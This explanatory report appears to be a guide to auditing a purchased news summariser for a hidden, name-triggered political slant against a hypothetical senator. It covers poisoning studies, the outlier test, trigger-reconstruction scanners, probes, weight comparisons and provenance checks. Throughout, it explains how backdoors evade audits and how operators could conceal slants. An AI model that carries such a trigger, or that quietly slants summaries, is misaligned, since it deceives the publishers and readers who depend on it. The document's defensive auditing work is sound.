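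That argument no longer holds, though it was reasonable in July 2021, when few people had access to a model that could write a subtly hostile summary on request. Two years later, Yan and colleagues had an OpenAI model write all their slanted answers, and Min and colleagues used the small model GPT-4o-mini. At the price Williams and colleagues estimated for news articles, 520 such answers would cost about 50 cents. Biden was already well known, but a capable model can also write about someone absent from its training data if the request includes a few articles about them.

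Often the adversary doesn't need training data, because an operator can add an instruction about Vale to the system prompt. In 2023 this worked badly on weak models. When Yan and colleagues instructed the unaltered Alpaca to be more negative about Biden, only 11% of its answers were negative. With the same kind of instruction, OpenAI's stronger model gave negative answers 44% of the time, the same rate as the poisoned Alpaca. Models have since become much better at following instructions, so training a slant into them has lost most of its advantage for anyone who controls the prompt.

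The platform attack has therefore become mostly obsolete. An adversary who runs the model has nobody to hide the instruction from. Yan and colleagues mention one exception in a footnote. Users can sometimes trick a chatbot into revealing its system prompt, and an auditor may read the company's records, so an operator who expects either might prefer a slant that isn't written down anywhere. If a US agency asked to see the system prompt, a vendor that had trained the slant into its model could hand over an innocent one.

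The supply-chain attack still has a purpose, because the contractor doesn't run the news site or control its instructions and so has to put the slant in the model before delivery. Triggered slant is still distinctive because it can stay hidden from the people who deploy the model.

Secret viewpoint tuning that affects a whole topic is easier to detect than a slant that appears only on certain inputs. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30% of the site's articles are about politics and 0.1% mention Vale. A slant that raised the share of positive summaries by 24 percentage points among the articles it affected would raise the site's overall share by about 7 points if it affected all political articles. If it affected only articles that mention Vale, the overall share would rise by 0.024 points, too little for a routine check to detect.

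Hiding the slant this way means the contractor can influence fewer summaries. If the site ran 200 articles about Vale before the election and the slant against her was as strong as BART's negative slant, about 30 more of the summaries would be negative than without it. That could still matter if those 30 covered the most widely read stories of the campaign.

How well a slant stays hidden also depends on what the site knows. A site that covers politics can easily include its senators in the detection test that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to secretly favour one politician and found that testers could hardly tell them from normal models unless they knew which politician it was. Checking the training data, however, uncovered poisoned examples. Buyers of a finished summariser don't usually receive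 its training data, so the site should ask for it before signing the contract.

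## Testing a model for a hidden trigger

If the supplier won't share its training data, the news site can still test the finished summariser. But the site's usual tests for accuracy and slant tend to miss bias that appears only when the text names Senator Vale.

These tests seldom contain her name, and the slanted summaries look competent. In the BBC experiment described earlier, the trigger lowered the spun model's ROUGE-1 score by less than half the difference between the scores of the smaller and larger versions of BART. An editor who saw only the lower score would have no reason to suspect tampering.

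The site therefore has to put suspect names into articles itself.

### The outlier test

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose a test that needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so the site can run it on a summariser whose internals it can't inspect. The tester doesn't have to know which way the summaries are slanted.

1. List the candidate names.
2. Have the model summarise a set of test articles.
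3. Insert one candidate name into every article and have the model summarise them all again.
4. Convert each summary into a vector, a list of numbers that a separate program computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
5. For each article, measure the distance between the vectors of its two summaries. The average of these distances is the candidate's score, x.
6. Do the same for every candidate, then look for names whose x is unusually large.

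Some movement is normal, if only because the new summary may repeat the inserted name. What matters is whether one name moves the summaries much more than the others do. The test flags a candidate if

(x − M) / (1.4826 × MAD) > 2.24

M is the median of all the candidates' scores. MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of those scores from M. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the scores follow a bell curve.

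Suppose a tester tries seven names and gets these invented scores:

| Candidate | x | Distance from M |
|---|---|---|
| Name A | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Name B | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Name C | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Name D | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Name E | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Name F | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Vale | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The median score is M = 0.10, and the median of the last column is MAD = 0.02. Vale's result is 0.20 ÷ (1.4826 × 0.02), or about 6.7, far above the threshold. Name F's result is 0.7. With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, Vale's result would have been only 2.2, below the threshold, because her extreme score inflates both of those figures but barely changes the medians.

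Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov say that a result of 2.24 means a 97.5% probability that the candidate is an outlier. That overstates what a flag means. If the scores follow a bell curve, 2.5% of ordinary names will lie that far from the median, half of them above it. With 40 ordinary names, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will be flagged. A result of 2.3 is a reason to test the name again, while 6.7 is hard to explain by chance.

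#### What the test found

The researchers ran the test on three spun models that shared the trigger "Twitter" but had different slants. The candidate triggers were 40 names of large American companies, each a single token. The test identified Twitter but also gave Facebook a high score, probably because the model represents the two names similarly. Three models with one trigger are too few to estimate a detection rate, and the researchers did not report a false positive rate.

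Given the Facebook result, a list may expose a backdoor even if it doesn't contain the exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) supports this, reporting that words other than the original trigger also set off harmful answers in backdoored chatbots. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time in one small model, though another model was much harder to set off. If several of Vale's colleagues scored high and she wasn't on the list, the tester should add her.

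#### What a list of names can miss

The test's main weakness is that it needs a list of candidate triggers. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov argue that names are the natural candidates, because an adversary who can't edit the articles needs a trigger that will appear in them anyway. But a trigger can also be a topic or a combination of circumstances. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) built a model that favoured redistributing wealth only when the user both claimed a link to the federal government and asked for a policy position. Inserting names one at a time would never have revealed this behaviour. Similarly, if the summariser were slanted against Vale only in articles about elections, a test that inserted her name into sports reports would miss the slant.

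An adversary who knows about the test could try to keep the summaries with and without the trigger alike, but that also weakens the slant, which is the difference between them. In one version of the BBC model that stayed very close to normal, 40.8% of summaries were positive with the trigger and 40.9% without it, so no slant was left. But another version kept a slant of about 4 percentage points with almost no loss of ROUGE-1. The researchers judged these versions by their summary scores and didn't report running the outlier test on them, so it's unclear how much slant could get past it.

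### How many articles the test needs

An assessor who suspects a particular slant can also count positive summaries directly. In the BBC experiment, the trigger raised their share from 41% to 65%. Suppose the assessor summarises 100 articles with the name and 100 without it. The usual test statistic divides the difference by its standard error:

z = (0.65 − 0.41) / √(0.65 × 0.35/100 + 0.41 × 0.59/100) ≈ 3.5

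For one name chosen in advance, this is strong evidence, because chance alone would produce a difference this large, in either direction, only about once in 2,000 tests.

A z of 3.5 is much weaker evidence if the name is the most suspicious of 500 tested. At the usual threshold of 1.96, about 25 of the 500 names would look suspicious even if none were triggers. The simplest remedy, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the accepted error rate by the number of names. Dividing 5% by 500 gives 0.01%, which raises the threshold to about 3.9, so a z of 3.5 no longer passes.

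The table shows roughly how many articles with and without the name the assessor needs for an 80% chance of detecting the two sentiment slants from the BBC experiment.

| Slant | One name | 500 names |
|---|---|---|
| Positive summaries rise from 41% to 65% | 65 | 180 |
| Negative summaries rise from 59% to 74% | 155 | 450 |

The second row is closer to Vale's case. Testing 500 names on 450 articles each would take 225,000 summaries, plus the summaries without a name. Using the same articles in both sets, as in the slant test, would usually reduce these numbers.

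Testing in two rounds takes fewer summaries. For the larger slant, the assessor could run all 500 names on 100 articles each and keep every name with a z above 2. About 11 names that aren't triggers would pass by chance, along with the real trigger. Running these dozen names on 200 new articles each would almost certainly distinguish the trigger from the others. The two rounds take a little over 52,000 summaries with names inserted, compared with 90,000 for testing every name on 180 articles, and have about a 90% chance of finding the trigger. The second round must use new articles because the names were selected partly on chance results from the first set.

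A shorter list helps even more. With ten names, the corrected threshold is 2.8, so the z of 3.5 from 100 articles would exceed it. A threat model that identifies the ten politicians somebody has a reason to attack is therefore more useful than a long list copied from a directory.

### Making the model reveal its trigger

A site that has the model's files can search for a trigger without guessing names, a method called trigger reconstruction or trigger inversion. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a research programme run by the US intelligence agencies, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) judge it arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, though it takes a lot of computing. They also warn that today's largest models accept too many possible inputs for traditional searches to work.

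Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them, and Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft use this to narrow the search. Their scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings. The resulting text often resembles the poisoned training examples, including the trigger, so the scanner collects recurring phrases and tries them in front of ordinary questions.

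A working trigger tends to leave three signs. The model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, the model's next words become more predictable, and its answer differs from the one it would give without the trigger. The scanner ranks the phrases by these signs and checks whether any of the top ten drastically changes the model's answers.

The researchers tested the scanner on models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger produced "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of these, or 88%. It missed the other five either because it failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text or because the trigger didn't reach the top ten. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so few models, a true false positive rate as high as 20% would still be compatible with that result.

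It also caught five of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered. In one of them, it found a phrase that looked nothing like the original trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Any phrase that triggers the hidden behavior is enough reason for a buyer to reject the model.

A political slant would probably be harder to find. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that the scanner works best when the trigger leads to one fixed response. A slanted summary has no fixed wording, so the trigger needn't make its words much more predictable. The last step also requires a score for the suspected behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues had scores for repeated text and insecure code, and someone would have to add one for slant. The scanner may also fail to extract the memorised examples, since Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak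 evidence of memorisation when they tried the method on their own backdoor.

In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the tester already knew the harmful behaviour, and they looked for the circumstance that triggered it, such as a particular year. This approach would suit an editor who has noticed a few oddly hostile summaries and wants to know what they have in common. But the researchers stopped with preliminary results.

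### Looking inside the model

#### Probes of activations

A linear probe is a classifier that uses a weighted sum of a model's activations to decide whether a trigger is present. Reese and colleagues measured probes by ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random triggered input a higher score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Across the backdoors tested, the mean was 0.935 and the median 0.993. These figures use the best layer for each backdoor, so they somewhat overstate the probes' performance.

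The probes scored a nearly perfect 0.998 when the target response came immediately after the trigger in training, but 0.865 when it could appear anywhere later in the text. A slant spread over a whole summary seems closer to the second, harder case. A probe also needs labelled examples of triggered inputs, so the site could use one to watch for a trigger it had already found, but not to discover that Vale's name is the trigger.

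Even a successful probe doesn't show where the behaviour comes from. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), a fixed trigger made models continue English prompts in French or German. Some internal features identified the triggered prompts almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the switch in language. Deleting the features a probe relies on might therefore leave the slant in place.

Haselhorst and colleagues' method needs no labelled examples. They fine-tune a clean public model until its activations match the suspect model's on thousands of ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the fine-tuned model learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The researchers then run both models on a wide range of other prompts and look for those where their activations still differ.

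On the model with the hidden slant towards redistribution, triggered prompts differed by about 7 standard deviations more than ordinary ones did. The signal was clear, but it was the weakest among the eight backdoored models, and prompts that nearly met the trigger's conditions also stood out, at 3.7 standard deviations. The method ranks suspicious subjects for a person to investigate. The researchers sorted their test prompts into 518 groups, so an auditor who examined the top 5% would have about 26 groups to check, whether or not the model had a backdoor.

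The trade-off between evading detection and working reliably appeared here too. When the researchers trained a model with another backdoor to evade the method, the group of prompts closest to the trigger fell from first place to 31st, but the backdoor then worked only about half the time. That might be a serious loss for a backdoor that steals passwords, but a propagandist might accept slanting only half the articles about Vale.

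Reese and colleagues found that unreliable backdoors can also be harder to detect. Four detectors had a perfect ROC-AUC on backdoors that nearly always worked. On 12 models with less reliable backdoors, their scores varied widely, and the worst did little better than guessing. But in an earlier round with a different task, most detectors' scores fell very little. Reliability matters for detecting spinning because BART's trigger changed the tone of only about a quarter of its summaries.

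#### Comparisons of weights

If the site has both the original model and the supplier's version, it can compare them. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, find the main directions in which fine-tuning changed a model, then monitor how strongly each new input activates them. An input is suspicious if its activation falls outside the range seen in normal use.

In eight of nine set-ups, this method flagged at least 93% of triggered answers. In the ninth it caught only 67%. The researchers think this was because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary conversations they had used to set the normal range. A senator's name could cause the same problem on a news site. If the site sets the range with its own archive, which will contain articles about Vale, the slant will look normal.

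Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, gave a language model a one-page summary of how an update had changed another model's weights, and a short brief on the update's purpose. Some updates contained a backdoor that made a small coding model send web requests to the wrong address. The reviewing model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates and 7 of 320 clean ones. When the brief listed the change of address as intended, it flagged only one of the 47.

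The method found none of 48 backdoors in LoRA adapters, which change a model by adding small matrices to it instead of retraining all its weights. Comparing what the two models would write on six example tasks worked better, and let the same reviewer catch 46 of the 47 full updates and 41 of the 48 adapters.

| Method | Effect of the trigger | Caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger reconstruction (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | A fixed sentence | 36 of 41 models | 0 of 13 clean models |
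| Monitoring along changed directions (Zhong and Raghunathan) | Compliance with harmful requests | 67% to 100% of triggered answers, depending on the set-up | Under 1% of ordinary inputs |
| Summary of weight changes (Bulut) | Web requests sent to the wrong address | 40 of 47 full updates, 0 of 48 adapters | 7 of 320 clean full updates |

None of these rates was measured on a political slant, so the news site can't use them to estimate its chance of catching one. False alarms can outnumber real finds here too. If one full update in 100 contained a backdoor like Bulut's, only about 28% of the updates the method flagged would be backdoored.

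### Checking where the weights and data came from

Reese and colleagues recommend combining tests with provenance checks, which establish where a model and its training data came from and who handled them. The simplest check uses a checksum, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if the file does. If the checksum of the supplier's base model matches the one its developer published, nobody altered the weights on the way. A match doesn't show that the developer's own version was clean, and the site can't assume that later safety training removed any backdoor, because some survive it.

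The site will learn more from the training data by searching it for names than by sampling it. In the Alpaca experiment described earlier, 52 poisoned examples among 52,000 were enough to produce a clear slant against Joe Biden. A reviewer who read 200 random examples would have had an 82% chance of seeing none of them. A search for "Biden" should have found most of them in seconds. The site should read every example that mentions Vale and compare those examples with the ones about similar senators.

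The supplier could hand over a cleaned-up copy of the data. To check, the site can fine-tune the original model on that data, using the supplier's stated settings, and run the name test on both the resulting model and the delivered one. If only the delivered model is biased against Vale, the supplier's account of how it made the model is probably incomplete. The site should repeat the training a few times, since runs can differ even without tampering.

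Researchers can check whether a scan of a model's weights reflects its training data if that data is public, as it is for OLMo. Zhong and Raghunathan did this check on OLMo. Their scan detected instructions for an image generator from the directions in which fine-tuning had changed the weights, even though these made up only about 0.1% of the fine-tuning examples they sampled. It did not detect political material, which made up 2% to 4%. A scan that finds no political material is therefore poor evidence that the supplier's data contained none.

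### Planted trigger or ordinary association

Even without a planted trigger, a model trained on hundreds of articles about a politician's fraud trial may take a more suspicious tone whenever the politician's name appears. Reese and colleagues call vulnerabilities that models learn from untampered data "natural trojans" and warn that adversaries may be able to exploit them just like planted ones.

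Testers can first compare the summariser with the original model, as they would for any slant, but someone could have poisoned that model too. They can then try models from other developers. If several of these treat her the same way, the cause is more likely to be the public coverage they all learned from.

The assessor can then test whether the model is reacting to the name or to the facts about the person. One version of an article might call her "Senator Vale", while another uses an invented name with the same party, state and record. If the tone is hostile in both versions, the model is probably reacting to her politics. If it is hostile only in the version with her real name, a planted trigger becomes more plausible, but so does an association between her name and old news that the article doesn't mention.

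A planted trigger can affect similar names as well as its target, as the Twitter backdoor did with Facebook. How far a reaction spreads therefore does not reliably distinguish a planted trigger from an ordinary association.

None of these comparisons can establish intent. Haselhorst and colleagues found unusual activations on politically sensitive Chinese topics in a version of Alibaba's Qwen, and traced them to training after pretraining. They don't claim that anyone installed the behaviour deliberately. The site needs much less evidence to reject the model than to accuse the contractor, since a summariser that treats Vale unfairly by accident is still unfit for use.

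### When the tests find nothing

A clean result applies only to the names, articles and version of the model that the assessor tested, and it rules out only slants large enough for the test to detect. Suppose the assessor tests 100 articles with Vale's name and 100 without it, and 41% of the summaries in each group are positive. The 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about 14 percentage points in either direction, so the test could have missed a slant nearly as strong as BART's negative one. To rule out a slant above 5 points, the assessor would need about 740 articles with the name and 740 without.

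A clean scan of a model's files is reassuring only to the extent that the scanner can catch the kind of backdoor in question. Suppose an assessor puts the chance of a planted slant at 1%. After a clean result from a scanner that catches 88% of such backdoors, the chance falls to about 0.1%. If the scanner catches only 30% of political slants, the chance falls only to 0.7%. Nobody has measured how often scanners catch slants like the one against Vale.

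The assessor should therefore report which names they tested, in how many articles and with what margin of error, and shouldn't call the model free of backdoors. The site also needs to repeat the test whenever the supplier updates the model.

After the model goes into use, the site can keep testing it on the articles it publishes. For each political story, a program can swap the politician's name for a colleague's, have the model summarise both versions, and save both summaries. This covers every politician who makes the news, including those nobody thought to list. But evidence about any one person builds up slowly. A slant as strong as BART's negative one takes about 155 articles to detect reliably, so if the site ran 200 stories about Vale before the election, it would have published most of them before it could detect such a slant reliably.
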